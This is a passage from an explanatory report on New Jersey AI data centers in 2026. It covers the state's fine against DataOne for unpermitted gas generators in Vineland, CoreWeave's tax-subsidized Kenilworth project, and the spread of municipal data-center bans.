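The DEP said its inspectors had seen no generators on their previous visit, in December 2025. Hayes (2026), in *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility*, went further, reporting that the DEP said the generators "were not present" then. DataOne, however, said that 16 had been operating since October.

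Both the letter and the DEP's narrower statement could be true. The site covers more than 100 acres, and inspectors may have visited another part of it or mistaken the generators for construction equipment. The DEP has not explained the difference between the two. A spokesperson declined to comment on the letter, and Commissioner Ed Potosnak's office refused Floodlight an interview.

The inspectors also had reasons to come back before July. DataOne's application for large gas engines was pending with the DEP until May, so the agency knew the company wanted to make its own power. In many of their noise complaints to the county health department, neighbors named generators as the suspected source, according to records Floodlight obtained, but no public evidence shows that the county forwarded the complaints to the state.

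Tiffany Leone-Vespa, a neighbor, asked how anyone could install and run 62 generators without the authorities doing anything. "Clearly somebody wasn't doing their job," she told Simon.

The DEP found the generators almost a month before Floodlight published, but the drone flight revealed them to the public, and several activist groups credited it with exposing them. At the end of August the agency said it was still deciding whether DataOne had complied with the law. The coverage may have sped up that decision.

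### What air law requires before installation

New Jersey's Air Pollution Control Act requires the owner of a generator of 37 kilowatts or more to get a preconstruction permit before installing it and an operating certificate to run it, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center fined $1M for operating natural gas generators without permit* (2026). Each generator in Vineland was more than 50 times the 37-kilowatt threshold.

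Stricter rules apply to a major source, a site that could emit more than 25 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Regulators assume the equipment runs at full power all year unless a permit limits its use, so a company can't stay below the threshold just by promising to run its engines less.

Before construction, a major source must go through an environmental review, install the best available pollution controls and give the public a chance to comment. Southern New Jersey does not meet federal limits for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, so a new major source there normally has to offset the pollution it adds with cuts elsewhere.

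Bruce Buckheit, the former federal air enforcement chief, told Floodlight that DataOne's activities "violate federal law". He thought the company should immediately shut down the generators and pay a fine for the illegal emissions. No court appears to have decided whether DataOne broke federal law.

DataOne argued that the generators did not need permits. It does not appear to have published its reasoning, but it calls them "temporary", and federal rules treat some portable engines differently from permanent ones. An engine generally stops counting as portable if it stays in one place for more than 12 months, and replacing it with another that does the same job does not restart the 12 months. If DataOne is relying on this exemption, its argument is weak for the generators that arrived in July 2025 but could be stronger for those that arrived in 2026. It would also have to show that the state's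 37-kilowatt rule did not apply.

### How much the generators polluted

Simon sent technical data about the generators to Buckheit and to Xiaomeng Jin, an assistant professor of environmental sciences at Rutgers University. Jin estimated that they had emitted about 140 tons of nitrogen oxides, which would put DataOne among the state's five largest emitters of 2025. Both experts concluded that the generators could emit more than 1,500 tons a year at full use. That is nearly twice the legal limit for the Linden Cogeneration gas plant, the state's largest emitter of nitrogen oxides.

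The two estimates are consistent. Dividing 140 tons by 46,000 hours gives about 6 pounds an hour for each generator. If all 62 ran nonstop for a year at that rate, they would emit about 1,650 tons. Just one would emit about 27 tons, which could be enough to make the site a major source.

At full power, 6 pounds an hour is about 3 pounds per megawatt-hour (MWh). That is near the federal limit for new gas engines of this size, so the estimate doesn't depend on the generators being unusually dirty. The rate is about 1,500 times what Bloom Energy publishes for its fuel cells, so DataOne's planned switch to fuel cells would greatly reduce this kind of pollution.

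Some press coverage blurred the difference between what the generators had emitted and what they could emit. Floodlight reported that the operation could emit more than half as much nitrogen oxides as New Jersey's entire power sector. That is true of the 1,500-ton figure for potential emissions, but estimated actual emissions were less than a tenth of that.

Researchers have linked nitrogen oxides to asthma, heart attacks and early death. Jin called them the most important air pollutant in the United States by number of people affected, although many researchers attribute more deaths to fine particles. Gas engines also release carbon monoxide, formaldehyde and some unburned methane. New Jersey LCV, an environmental group, welcomed the fine in its *NJ LCV Statement on Sherrill Administration Enforcement Action Against Vineland Data Center* (2026) but called the machines "dirty diesel generators".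 The generators run on natural gas, which produces much less soot than diesel.

Two schools are roughly a mile from the generators, and some houses are much closer. Nobody appears to have published air measurements from those schools or houses, or a computer model of how the exhaust spreads. Jin's 140 tons is an estimate of what left the exhaust pipes. How much of it people breathed depended on the wind, the height of the exhaust and how quickly it mixed with cleaner air. Very little may have reached the schools on a breezy afternoon, while nearby houses could have had much more on a still night, when cool air near the ground traps pollution.

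In Floodlight's documentary, Leone-Vespa asks, "What am I breathing in? What am I being exposed to?" A major-source permit review would normally have included a model to estimate that exposure. DataOne started the generators without that review, so residents can't look up the answer. Monitors at the schools could measure current pollution, but not the levels from last winter or spring.

### The order of September 22

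The DEP acted against DataOne on September 22, eight weeks after the inspection. Newsroom America's *New Jersey Fines Vineland Data Center $1.07 Million for Air Pollution Violations* (2026) calls the decision an "Administrative Order and Notice of Civil Administrative Penalty Assessment". The order set out what DataOne had to do about the generators, and the notice fined the company $1.07 million for past violations. The New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's *Procedures for assessment and payment of civil administrative penalties* requires the agency to send such a notice by certified mail or deliver it in person.

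The fine comes to about $17,000 per generator. The governor's announcement and the news reports give only the total. By law, the DEP can fine a company up to $10,000 for a first offense, so it probably counted more than one offense per generator. In the headline of its news release, reprinted by Targeted News Service, the DEP accuses DataOne of "building and operating" the generators without permits, and it may have treated these as separate violations.

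The agency could have sought a much larger fine. State law treats each day of a continuing violation as a new offense. The 46,000 hours equal more than 1,900 full days of operation by one generator, so at $10,000 a day the maximum would have exceeded $19 million. State regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the agency would have had to defend such a sum on appeal. Still, the fine was closer to a penalty for having 62 unpermitted generators than for each day DataOne used them.

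The $1.07 million fine was also small compared with the project. Microsoft's contract averages about $397,000 an hour over its five years, so it brings in that amount in less than three hours. The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft pays Nebius, while the state fined DataOne, which has not said how much rent it collects.

Comparing the fine with the cost of electricity avoids that problem. The generators ran for a combined 46,000 hours, so the fine is about $23 per generator for each hour it ran, or about $12 per MWh at full power. Bloom's service fees for the fuel cells could be about $119 per MWh, before the cost of gas. A company that urgently needed power could consider the extra $12 per MWh worth paying.

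Governor Mikie Sherrill called the fine "the largest in state history", while the DEP said only that it was by far the largest enforcement action against a data center in New Jersey. The DEP's claim is safer because an earlier fine was probably larger than DataOne's after adjusting for inflation. Years earlier, when Lisa Jackson ran the department, it fined a wood recycler in Lawrence Township more than $1 million for running diesel equipment without air permits, according to CDRecycler's *NJ DEP hits wood recycler with steep fine*.

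DataOne may end up paying less than the full fine. In 2021 the DEP agreed to cut an air pollution penalty against Vineland's own electric utility by 25 percent, from $77,800 to $58,350, according to a City of Vineland settlement resolution (2021). A similar cut would reduce DataOne's fine to about $800,000.

### Forty-five more days

The order gave DataOne 45 days, until November 6, to deal with the missing permits, and the DEP let the generators run in the meantime. Accounts differ on what the company had to do by then. A DEP spokesperson said that DataOne had to apply for the permits and obtain them or stop operating (Simon, 2026, *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal*). Floodlight wrote in November that it had to apply for them or stop.

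A company can prepare an application for a major-source permit in 45 days, but it could hardly get the permit that quickly, because the review can take a year or more. If DataOne had to have the permits by the deadline, the order amounted to a delayed shutdown. If it only had to apply by then, it could keep the generators running for months while the DEP reviewed the application.

At the rate DataOne was using the generators in August, the 45-day grace period alone could have doubled the pollution that led to the fine. If 45 generators had run throughout, they would have added about 48,600 hours of operation, slightly more than the total before the July inspection. At the same rate of pollution, they would have released nearly 150 more tons of nitrogen oxides.

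Buckheit suspected that the company was "breathing a sigh of relief". Matt Williams, board chair of Sustain South Jersey, said that $1 million does not affect a company like DataOne and that the state should have stopped the generators at once. The wood recycler's case gives this argument some support, because the DEP threatened to order the recycler to stop unless it got its permits immediately. But Jackson said the recycler had repeatedly defied earlier orders, and no similar order to DataOne is publicly known.

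The DEP has not said why it allowed the generators to keep running. It may have expected the fuel cells to replace them within weeks, or wanted to avoid a court fight with companies that had a lot to lose. An immediate shutdown would have cut off most of the electricity for a data center that was already serving a customer. Those would be practical reasons for a short delay, but the objection remains that DataOne had created the problem by connecting the computers before it had a legal way to power them. Buckheit had predicted in August that the company would not stop unless ordered to, because data center developers seem to believe "it's better to ask for forgiveness than for permission."

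Other reactions were mostly favorable. Ben Dziobek, the executive director of CRAN, called the fine a "great step forward" but told Hayes he wanted the governor's office to actively monitor DataOne and other construction sites. A spokesperson for Congressman Jeff Van Drew, who had described the data center as a local matter, said the state's action was "totally appropriate". Several executives involved in the project had donated to Van Drew's campaigns. His Democratic opponent, Zack Mullock, said the fine proved that residents had been right to ask questions.

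### DataOne's change of position

DataOne first responded that it disagreed with the DEP about the generators but would apply for air permits. It also said it was moving to "low-emission, quiet fuel cells" and already had the necessary approvals for them. Microsoft said it was helping DataOne complete the move to permanent power.

By November 5, DataOne had asked for a hearing to contest the fine and was again arguing that the generators did not need permits, according to Simon (2026) in *The investigation into the NJ data center emitting staggering amounts of pollution*. The generators were still running that day, one day before the deadline.

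DataOne had the right to ask for a hearing. In New Jersey, an administrative law judge usually hears such a case and recommends a decision, which the head of the agency can accept, change or reject. The company can then appeal to a state court. This can take many months, and a company normally doesn't have to pay the fine until the agency issues a final order. By then the fuel cells may have replaced the generators, and the dispute would be mainly about money.

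### The site after November 6

DataOne planned to keep most of the generators running after the deadline. TechSpot reported that in November the company asked to keep 58 of them running. That request may have been the permit application DataOne had promised in September, since it could have applied while still arguing that it didn't need a permit.

Fifty-eight generators could supply about 115 MW, well above what the first phase needs. Some would presumably be spares, but the request also suggests that DataOne wanted to power more computers before the fuel cells were ready. If all 58 ran at full power all year, they would emit about 1,500 tons of nitrogen oxides.

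As of December 5, neither the DEP nor the press appears to have reported a decision on that request. There is also no public report that the DEP has granted an air permit, held the hearing, collected the fine or forced DataOne to stop the generators. It is unclear whether the hearing request postponed the November 6 deadline. If it did not, and DataOne missed the deadline, each further day of operation could count as a new violation.

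The first block of fuel cells was reportedly running by late October, but DataOne's November request suggests that the fuel cells could not yet replace the generators.

DataOne expected the data center to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. Nobody appears to have confirmed that it has, and financial news from November gives some reason for doubt. ServerNews' *У необлачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reported that Microsoft had cut its forecast of capital spending for the year by $5 billion, and that its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said delays at outside AI cloud companies had held down its spending. A week later, Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported that Nebius's quarterly revenue had grown by 571 percent despite the delays. Nebius has other data centers, so the delays may not be at Vineland.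 Still, full capacity by December 31 looks unlikely, because only one block of fuel cells has been reported running and there is a request to keep 58 generators.

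## April to November 2026: the Kenilworth data center on the former Merck campus

Another large AI data center is under construction about 90 miles northeast of Vineland in Kenilworth, a Union County borough of about two square miles. Its owner, CoreWeave, is based in Livingston, New Jersey. Like Nebius, CoreWeave fills data centers with GPUs and sells the computing capacity. The project will cost nearly $1.8 billion, according to *CoreWeave begins $1.8 billion data center project in Kenilworth* (Burd, 2025). The project had been public since October 2024, but residents don't appear to have organized against it until April 2026.

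### From laboratory to data center

The site is part of the Northeast Science and Technology Center (NEST), a 107-acre campus that was once the headquarters of the drug company Merck. The borough council declared the campus an area in need of redevelopment in May 2024 and adopted a redevelopment plan that September, according to the Borough of Kenilworth's *Authorizing Funding Agreement with CoreWeave, Inc. for Pre-Development Activities* (2025). A month later, CoreWeave and Governor Phil Murphy announced that the company had leased a former laboratory there. ROI-NJ's *CoreWeave to take 280K SF space at the NEST in Kenilworth* (2024) reported that CoreWeave planned to spend $1.2 billion converting it into a data center.

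In August 2025 CoreWeave bought the building and 27 adjacent acres for $322 million. The company would probably build another 100 MW of capacity on that land, according to The Real Deal's *CoreWeave pays $322M for slice of NJ campus in AI-fueled data center* (2025).

By then the planning board had approved the project in two steps. On April 24, 2025, it voted 10 to 0 for a new electrical substation, to stand behind a 14-foot brick wall and 169 evergreens, according to *Special of the Planning Board of the Borough of Kenilworth* (2025). On May 15 it voted 8 to 0 for the data center. CoreWeave's attorney, Stephen Hehl, told the board that the redevelopment plan already allowed the use and that the two variances were minor. Board members asked about hazardous materials and space for vehicles to turn. Nobody from the public spoke about the project at either meeting.

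The laboratory has three stories and a basement. CoreWeave planned to keep the outer walls, replace the roof and windows, and put much of the machinery outdoors. The Kenilworth Planning Board's minutes for May 15 list 29 chillers on a raised steel platform, four water tanks and 31 standby generators. The generators would normally run only during tests and power failures, but the chillers could run day and night. Together, 29 equally loud chillers are about 15 decibels louder than one. The minutes record no questions about noise.

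Most reports give the size as about 400,000 square feet. Burd reported the exact figure as 392,600, with 284,500 in the old laboratory and 108,100 in new construction. CoreWeave may eventually build much more. In October 2025 the council considered a plan for the renovated laboratory and about 550,000 square feet of data centers, according to the Borough of Kenilworth's *Resolution Repealing and Replacing Resolution No. 25-129* (2025). The May 2025 minutes describe only the conversion of the laboratory and its outdoor equipment, so a large expansion would presumably need its own site plan approval.

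### Forty megawatts or 250

CoreWeave has given two very different figures for the project's power. In October 2025 its operations chief told the council that the laboratory would hold "a 40 megawatt supercomputer", according to Citizen Portal's *CoreWeave says it will redevelop former Merck site in Kenilworth* (2025), an AI-written summary of the meeting. But Inside Climate News' *Amid Affordability Crisis, New Jersey Hands $250 Million Tax Break* reported that CoreWeave says the finished campus could need up to 250 MW.

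CoreWeave is probably building the smaller system, 40 MW, now. Epoch AI judged about 30 chillers enough for 50 MW of computing in Vineland, so the 29 in Kenilworth would fit a 40 MW system if they are of similar size. The cost also fits the smaller figure. Epoch AI estimated that the first 50 MW in Vineland cost $1.9 billion, close to CoreWeave's $1.8 billion for Kenilworth. Spread over 250 MW, $1.8 billion would be only $7.2 million per megawatt, far too little to pay for the chips.

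The data center's electricity will come from the grid. Public Service Electric and Gas (PSE&G), the state's largest utility, will run the new substation, which an engineer told the planning board the site needed to bring in more power. In April 2026, Mayor Linda Karlovitch said CoreWeave had its own power source on the property and would not tap into the residential grid. She was probably referring to the substation, but a substation only lowers the voltage of electricity from transmission lines and doesn't generate any. The standby generators can produce electricity, but CoreWeave presented them to the board as backup.

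Karlovitch also said that PSE&G had conducted load studies to make sure the data center wouldn't affect the local grid. In a load study, engineers model whether power lines and transformers can carry a new customer's load when demand is highest, then work out what the utility has to upgrade. The mayor said CoreWeave, not residential customers, would pay for all the transmission upgrades.

But an ordinary load study does not measure the effect on PJM's capacity auctions, which have done more to raise New Jersey bills. Computing that uses 40 MW would need about 56 MW from the grid, based on Epoch AI's ratio for cooling and other overhead. That is less than 1 percent of PJM's latest capacity shortfall and close to what Vineland may take from its utilities. The full 250 MW would equal nearly 4 percent of the shortfall, a noticeable amount for one customer.

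The mayor said CoreWeave would use a closed cooling loop, which "avoids continuous use of local water". That is plausible for a system with chillers, but she did not say how much water it would need to fill the loop or on hot days.

### The $250 million tax credit

CoreWeave is the only company to receive a tax credit from the Next New Jersey Program – AI, a $500 million state program that Murphy signed into law in July 2024. The board of the New Jersey Economic Development Authority (NJEDA) approved $250 million for the Kenilworth project on November 12, 2025, with 11 votes in favor (NJEDA, 2025). CoreWeave is to receive $50 million a year for five years. In return, it must create 143 well-paid jobs and keep them in the state for ten years.

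The amount of a credit is the lowest of three figures, which NJEDA's *Next New Jersey Program* sets out:

| Limit | Result for CoreWeave |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent of the investment for each new job | About $257 million |
| 25 percent of the investment | About $450 million |
| Maximum for any company | $250 million |

CoreWeave therefore qualified for the maximum, about $1.75 million per job. With 100 jobs, the program's minimum, it would have received about $180 million.

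The 143 promised jobs are hard to reconcile with what CoreWeave told the borough. It told the planning board that about 40 people would work at the data center, and later told the council about 30. CoreWeave's rule of thumb was half to three-quarters of a full-time job per megawatt, which gives 20 to 30 jobs for 40 MW and 125 to 188 for 250 MW. The promised total may depend on the larger campus. It may also include staff at a global command center that CoreWeave plans to put in the same building. The state can reduce or revoke the credit if the jobs don't appear.

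Peter Chen of New Jersey Policy Perspective asked Inside Climate News why the state needed to subsidize a booming industry. CoreWeave had announced the project a year before the award and started construction two months before it, which suggests it might have built the data center without the subsidy. But Murphy had signed the law at CoreWeave's offices, so the company may have counted on the money from the start. State Senator Raj Mukherji, a main sponsor of the law, said New Jersey could welcome AI companies and still make data centers pay for the upgrades they require.

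Chen also objected that the program does not require a community benefits agreement, a contract that commits a developer to specific local benefits. Two older state programs, whose unused money pays for the AI credits, do require one for large projects.

The state has not canceled CoreWeave's credit. A 2026 law ended only the $250 million that the program had not yet awarded, as The Jersey Vindicator explained in an opinion article calling CoreWeave's share a "corporate giveaway". NJEDA's *Next NJ Program* (2026), a table from August, still lists the full award and marks the program as closed. Some coverage, including a June report by Keating (2026) for the television station News 12, put the award at $230 million.

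The award was still drawing criticism in the fall. In *New Jersey is gambling on AI*, Tittel (2026) warned about CoreWeave's rising debt and the risk to taxpayers. The state can revoke the credit, which limits that risk, but it would have paid out all $250 million halfway through the ten-year commitment. If CoreWeave failed after that, the money could be hard to recover.

### The April protests and the subdivision hearing

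By the evening of April 19, more than 1,500 people had signed a petition to stop construction (Queally, 2026, *'We're going to have major issues.' Kenilworth residents push back*). Residents worried about water quality, flooding and electric bills. Brent Krueger said people heard about the project only through social media, "even though we're only 200 yards from the location".

Many opponents went to the planning board's meeting on April 28, where the data center was on the agenda, but the board was deciding only whether to subdivide the former Merck property. Queally (2026) reported in *Anger boils over as Kenilworth moves ahead with AI data center proposal* that the board did not answer questions about the data center and that nearby residents complained they had never received notice of the project.

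The board had a legal reason to limit the hearing to the subdivision. When a planning board considers a subdivision, it reviews matters such as the size of the new lots and their access to roads, and it can't reopen an earlier site plan approval. The 45-day period for challenging that approval in court had almost certainly ended too, because the board adopted the formal resolution on May 27, 2025, according to the Kenilworth Planning Board's *Regular Meeting of the Planning Board of the Borough of Kenilworth* (2025). The board and CoreWeave were still free to answer questions at a separate meeting.

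The complaint about notice is probably fair even if the borough followed the law. Krueger lived about 600 feet away, beyond the 200-foot limit for individual notice. For people that far away, the borough had posted its meeting schedule on a bulletin board and mailed it to two newspapers. One was The Star-Ledger, which stopped printing in February 2025. The governor had announced the project, but people had to be following business news or planning board agendas to learn about it in time.

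The protests continued at the council meeting on May 6. People brought cowbells and whistles, and high school students had gone door to door asking neighbors to come, according to Construction Owners' *New Jersey Residents Rally Against Proposed $1.8B Data Center in Kenilworth* (2026). Diane Moxley, from nearby Garwood, told News 12 that she knew it might be too late to stop the project but hoped a large turnout would make officials listen. Borough leaders replied that the time to stop it had long passed. They also said the site already had the infrastructure for more water and power, although the board had approved a new substation because the site needed more power.

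News 12 reported that the council had approved the sale of the land to CoreWeave. The sellers were private companies, so this probably refers to the council's later decisions about redevelopment. In August 2025 the council agreed that CoreWeave would pay the borough's legal and planning costs, starting with a $75,000 deposit. In October it conditionally named a CoreWeave company as the site's redeveloper. Both resolutions passed unanimously on the consent agenda.

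CoreWeave gave few details in reply. In a statement to reporters, it called its data centers "investments in the communities that host them" and promised to be a responsible neighbor. The mayor gave most of the specific assurances about power, water and costs, and argued that CoreWeave was filling the gap in jobs and tax revenue that Merck had left.

The main difference from Vineland is that CoreWeave will buy its power from the grid, while DataOne plans to generate most of its electricity on the site. Kenilworth's neighbors should therefore be spared generators that run every night, but the project will put more strain on PJM for each megawatt of computing. CoreWeave is also reusing a building on a campus that already had two substations, whereas DataOne built new ones near farms. The opposition developed in much the same way in both places. The boards approved the 2025 plans with no recorded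 public comment, and residents organized after construction had begun, as *The Big Greedy Data Center Next Door* (Aronoff, 2026) reported of Vineland.

### Neighboring towns and a 30-year tax deal

Opponents rallied again before the planning board's meeting on May 19, but construction continued. By November, a Kenilworth woman who had learned of the project only after construction started had formed a group that was alerting neighboring towns and winning bans on data centers there, according to *Angry residents in this NJ town are seeking neighboring data center bans* (2026), a post on the website Data Center Reporter. Those bans can't stop CoreWeave's project in Kenilworth.

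The opening date is uncertain. CoreWeave told the state that it expected to start operating in early 2027, while the mayor said construction would finish by the end of 2027. Both could be true if the data center opens in stages. In April, *AI data center under construction in Kenilworth draws mixed reactions from residents* (Queally, 2026) put completion a few months away, but by early December nobody appears to have reported that the data center was running.

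In October 2025 the council gave CoreWeave 120 days to sign a redevelopment agreement and let the mayor extend the deadline by 60 days. The latest possible deadline was mid-April 2026, and it is unclear whether the two sides signed in time. On December 2 the council was due to consider two agreements that were missing from the public agenda packet, according to Mark (2026), in *City Pushes $1.8B AI Data Center Deal Before Residents Can READ IT*. The post is a short introduction to a protest livestream, so it is weak evidence for what the agreements contain.

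Mark also wrote that CoreWeave wants a 30-year local tax deal, separate from the state credit and six times as long as DataOne's exemption in Vineland. New Jersey allows exemptions this long in redevelopment areas. The borough generally keeps 95 percent of the company's annual payment, and the schools get no automatic share. The council can't easily undo the site plan approval, but it could refuse the tax deal or ask for binding promises on noise and jobs in exchange for approving it. The final vote is scheduled for December 16.

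## February to December 2026: how town bans spread across New Jersey

Vineland and Kenilworth had both approved their data centers before most residents objected. In February 2026, other New Jersey municipalities began passing bans, often before any developer had applied to build. By October 28, 122 of the state's 564 municipalities, about 22 percent, had passed a ban or restriction, according to the latest count in *AI Data Centers* by the Association of New Jersey Environmental Commissions (ANJEC), which supports local environmental boards.

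| Date in 2026 | Municipality | Vote | Proposal at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Pemberton Township | Passed | None known |
| February 18 | New Brunswick | Unanimous | 27,000-square-foot data center |
| April 22 | Monroe (Gloucester County) | Passed | Warehouse and data center |
| May 19 | Millville | Unanimous | Online promotion, no application |
| May 28 | Andover Township | Unanimous | Developer interested in an industrial site |
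| June 11 | Red Bank | Passed | None known |
| June 23 | Medford | Unanimous | None |
| By July 13 | Neptune Township | Passed | None known |
| July 27 | Cherry Hill | Unanimous | None |
| August 12 | Bayonne | Unanimous | Plan that became public in 2025 |
| August 19 | Jersey City (industrial zones only) | Unanimous | None known |
| August 25 | Jackson | 4 to 1 | None |

Pemberton Township, in Burlington County, is usually described as the first New Jersey town to ban data centers, as it is in Stockton University's *Stockton Poll*. Councilman Harry Harper said the township had fought warehouses for so long that a ban "just made sense", and that one resident brought a draft ordinance, according to Pinelands Alliance's *From Pinelands to Highlands* (2026). The ban may not cover the whole township, because a March presentation by the Pinelands Commission (2026) lists it under industrial zones.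 Mannington Township, in Salem County, had introduced its own ban on February 5, but its *Ordinance No. 26-01* (2026) was not due for a final vote until March 5.

### Towns that faced a real proposal

New Brunswick's council removed data centers from the permitted uses in the redevelopment plan for 100 Jersey Avenue and restored plans for a park (Knapp, 2026, *New Brunswick rejects data center plan following public backlash*). The vote came nine days after city officials revealed the data center project, according to Food & Water Watch's *New Brunswick City Council Rejects Data Center* (2026). The change applied only to that redevelopment area, so it was not a citywide ban.

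Monroe Township allowed data centers before it banned them. In March 2025 it added them to the permitted uses on land that Hexa Builders wanted to develop, and the company applied for site plan approval that September, according to Scarinci Hollenbeck. A few dozen residents then objected at a planning board meeting. In January 2026 the mayor asked the council for more research, by the mayor's own account in South Jersey Media's *Data centers on the mayoral agenda*.

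On April 22 the Monroe Township council passed two ordinances, according to CBS News' *Monroe Township, New Jersey, bans data centers after concern from residents*. One removed data centers from the Hexa redevelopment plan, and the other banned them throughout the township. The council probably wanted both because a redevelopment plan can allow what ordinary zoning forbids. In *Ordinance O:25-2026* (2026), the council objected that data centers can take up a lot of land and offer few chances to reuse the buildings. The planning board rejected Hexa's application in May, and the developer is suing.

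Andover Township, in rural Sussex County, reversed itself within months. Officials first moved to rezone an industrial site for a data center. At a meeting on May 7, residents berated the township committee and police removed a speaker. Mayor Tom Walsh told The Township Journal that about 40 percent of the audience came from elsewhere and that many people supported the idea, but that he would not "tear the town apart over money". The committee repealed its earlier ordinances three weeks later. Walsh admitted he had been "naive" about the reaction, according to *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026). A developer has sued Andover too.

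The fight over a proposed data center in Bayonne began in December 2025. Sharon Ashe-Nadrowski campaigned for mayor partly on a ban and won in May, along with her entire council slate, according to *Bayonne says no to new data centers* (Brodner, 2026). The new council then removed data centers from the permitted uses in every zoning category.

Some of these projects were small. When East Greenwich, in Gloucester County, banned data centers in late May, American Tower had an application pending for a 17,000-square-foot one, according to WHYY's *Fleisher*. The computer rooms in DataOne's current Vineland plan would cover more than 40 times that area.

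### Towns that acted in advance

Medford had received no formal application when it passed its ban, which officials called a precaution (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). No developer had approached Cherry Hill either, "and we wanted to keep it that way," Mayor David Fleisher said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Cherry Hill joins a growing list of South Jersey municipalities*. He warned that once a developer applies, "legally it might be too late." New Jersey generally judges a complete application under the rules in force when the developer submitted it, so a later ban may not apply.

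Towns also lose little by acting early. Asbury Park's mayor, Tom Moor, called his decision "easy" because the city covers 1.4 square miles and has nowhere to put a data center. Jackson is much larger, but Councilman Chris Pollak, who introduced its ban, believed more than half of its land was pinelands or wetlands. Both spoke to Gothamist for *Nearly 100 NJ towns have banned data centers* (Hayes, 2026).

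Jackson's vote was less certain than most. *Jackson Votes To Ban Data Centers* (Vosseller, 2026) reports that some people feared the council would reject the ban because of a recent planning board decision. The council passed it, with only Councilman Ken Bressi voting against it.

Other towns combined their bans with wider political demands. Red Bank's council also became the first in the state to ask New Jersey to pause large data centers, according to Insider NJ's *Red Bank Bans Data Centers*. Neptune banned both data centers and immigration detention facilities (Knapp, 2026, *Neptune Township bans data centers and ICE detention facilities*).

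Towns kept proposing restrictions in the fall. Middletown introduced a ban on data centers in every zoning district in September, shortly after neighboring Holmdel adopted its own restrictions, according to Public Record NJ's *Middletown Township Introduces Ordinance to Ban Data Centers* (2026).

### Did Millville kill a 1.4-gigawatt project?

News outlets credited a ban in Millville, which borders Vineland, with stopping a project far larger than DataOne's. Carmona (2026), in *Millville bans data centers, killing largest proposed facility in New Jersey history*, reported that the vote ended a 2.6-million-square-foot project that would have drawn 1.4 gigawatts from the grid. WHYY described the ban as "effectively blocking" the project, and Business Insider's *New Jersey City at Center of AI Data Center Boom* (2026) reported that the decision brought it "to a halt".

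A company called A1 Data had been using a website to pitch a 66-acre campus with up to 2.9 million square feet and buildings as tall as 150 feet. But city officials told New Jersey 101.5 that nobody had submitted a plan. Mayor Dan Dixon said the ordinance was a precaution, not a response to a specific proposal. A1 Data did not immediately respond to Business Insider.

The advertised size also makes the project look speculative. It would have had about 21 MW per acre, compared with about 3 MW in Vineland. At the cost per megawatt Epoch AI estimated for Vineland's first phase, and with the same allowance for cooling, 1.4 gigawatts would cost about $38 billion. None of these reports names a customer, lender or utility that had agreed to take part. Carmona's figure of "billions of gallons" of water a year is realistic for evaporative cooling on that scale, but without a plan nobody could know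 how A1 Data would have cooled the site.

Millville's ban closed the site to A1 Data, which was advertising it and might have applied later. That is a much smaller achievement than stopping a 1.4-gigawatt project, and it makes Millville a poor example of what a ban can do against a developer with land, money and a pending application.

CRAN spent months in Millville campaigning for the ban, holding workshops and training residents to speak at meetings. Carmona reported that it brought hundreds of opponents to city meetings, including teenage climate activists and members of long-established farming families.

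### How a ban works

Many towns started from a model ordinance that the Pinelands Alliance (2026) published in February. Gothamist reported that CRAN and the Alliance drafted language and shared it with dozens of local lawmakers. But the Alliance's text matches almost word for word one that Warren County (2026), in the northwest of the state, was circulating by January. The Alliance dropped "rural" from a line about protecting a town's "rural character", which made the text easier for suburbs and cities to use.

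The model begins with a list of reasons and then does four main things:

1. It defines a data center as a facility that is "used primarily" to store, manage and process electronic data. The definition takes in the servers and equipment such as substations and generators.
2. It adds data centers, and any related uses, to the list of uses that the town does not permit in any zone.
3. It requires the clerk to notify the county planning board and neighboring towns at least ten days before the public hearing.
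4. It sends the draft to the town's planning board, which has 35 days to report any conflict with the master plan, the town's long-term guide to land use.

The last step matters because a council can adopt zoning that conflicts with the master plan only if a majority of its full membership votes for it and explains why. The model also has a severability clause, which keeps the rest of the ordinance in force if a court strikes down one part.

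The definition has no minimum size. The word "primarily" should exempt an office with a server room, but a small building that holds only servers would be illegal. Cherry Hill avoided doubt by expressly allowing the small server rooms that businesses use for their own files. The model's reasons, however, are about very large data centers that need 300 MW or use 3 to 5 million gallons of water a day, and those figures are a weak argument against a 17,000-square-foot building.

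Most New Jersey zoning codes already forbid uses they do not list, but without an explicit ban, a developer might call a data center something else, such as a warehouse. Many towns allow warehouses, and a data center looks much like one from outside. The Ocean County Board of Commissioners warned in a resolution that officials may judge a data center under a broad older category if the zoning does not define it.

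Mannington wrote its ordinance to prevent this. The title describes it as confirming that data centers are prohibited, and the text covers "functionally-equivalent but differently-named facilities". The version Mannington Township (2026) adopted also rules out treating a data center as a warehouse, office building or public utility. Millville instead tightened its definitions of warehouses, fulfillment centers and telecommunications facilities.

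Even under a townwide ban, a developer can ask the zoning board for a use variance, which takes five votes on a seven-member board. Christopher Dochney, a planner who worked on Cherry Hill's ordinance, said this is generally the hardest land use approval to get.

Some restrictions cover much less land. Jersey City's ordinance removes data centers and "cyber hotels" from the permitted uses in its industrial district, which is where the city had allowed standalone data centers. It does not ban every data center in the city, and the five that already share office buildings with other tenants are unaffected, according to 6sqft's *Jersey City bans data centers on industrial land* (2026). Lopatcong Township's *Ordinance No. 26-06* also covers a single zone, for research, offices and manufacturing, where a business cannot add a data center even as a secondary use.

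In a leaflet also called *AI Data Centers* (2026), ANJEC recommended that towns either ban data centers or limit them to industrial land. This advice would allow nearly the opposite of what Jersey City did.

### Why the count jumped from 38 to 93

CRAN announced in an August 25 press release that Jackson was the 38th New Jersey municipality to ban data centers. Insider NJ reprinted the release as *Jackson Becomes 38th New Jersey Town to Ban Data Centers* (2026). On September 2, Gothamist reported CRAN's new total of 93.

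The 55 bans added to the count in eight days were not all new. Ben Dziobek, CRAN's executive director, told Hayes that his coalition had helped to pass nearly 40 bans, and that after "deep research" he found many more that towns had passed without its help. The earlier number was therefore close to a count of the bans CRAN had helped to pass, although CRAN had presented it as the state total and news outlets repeated it.

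Until then, CRAN's count of town bans had risen steadily. Neptune was the 25th town in mid-July and Jersey City the 34th on August 19. North Brunswick, East Brunswick and Stafford brought the count to 37 on August 24, according to Insider NJ's *North Brunswick, East Brunswick, and Stafford Township Ban Data Centers*. The count rose by about two a week over that period, fastest at the end.

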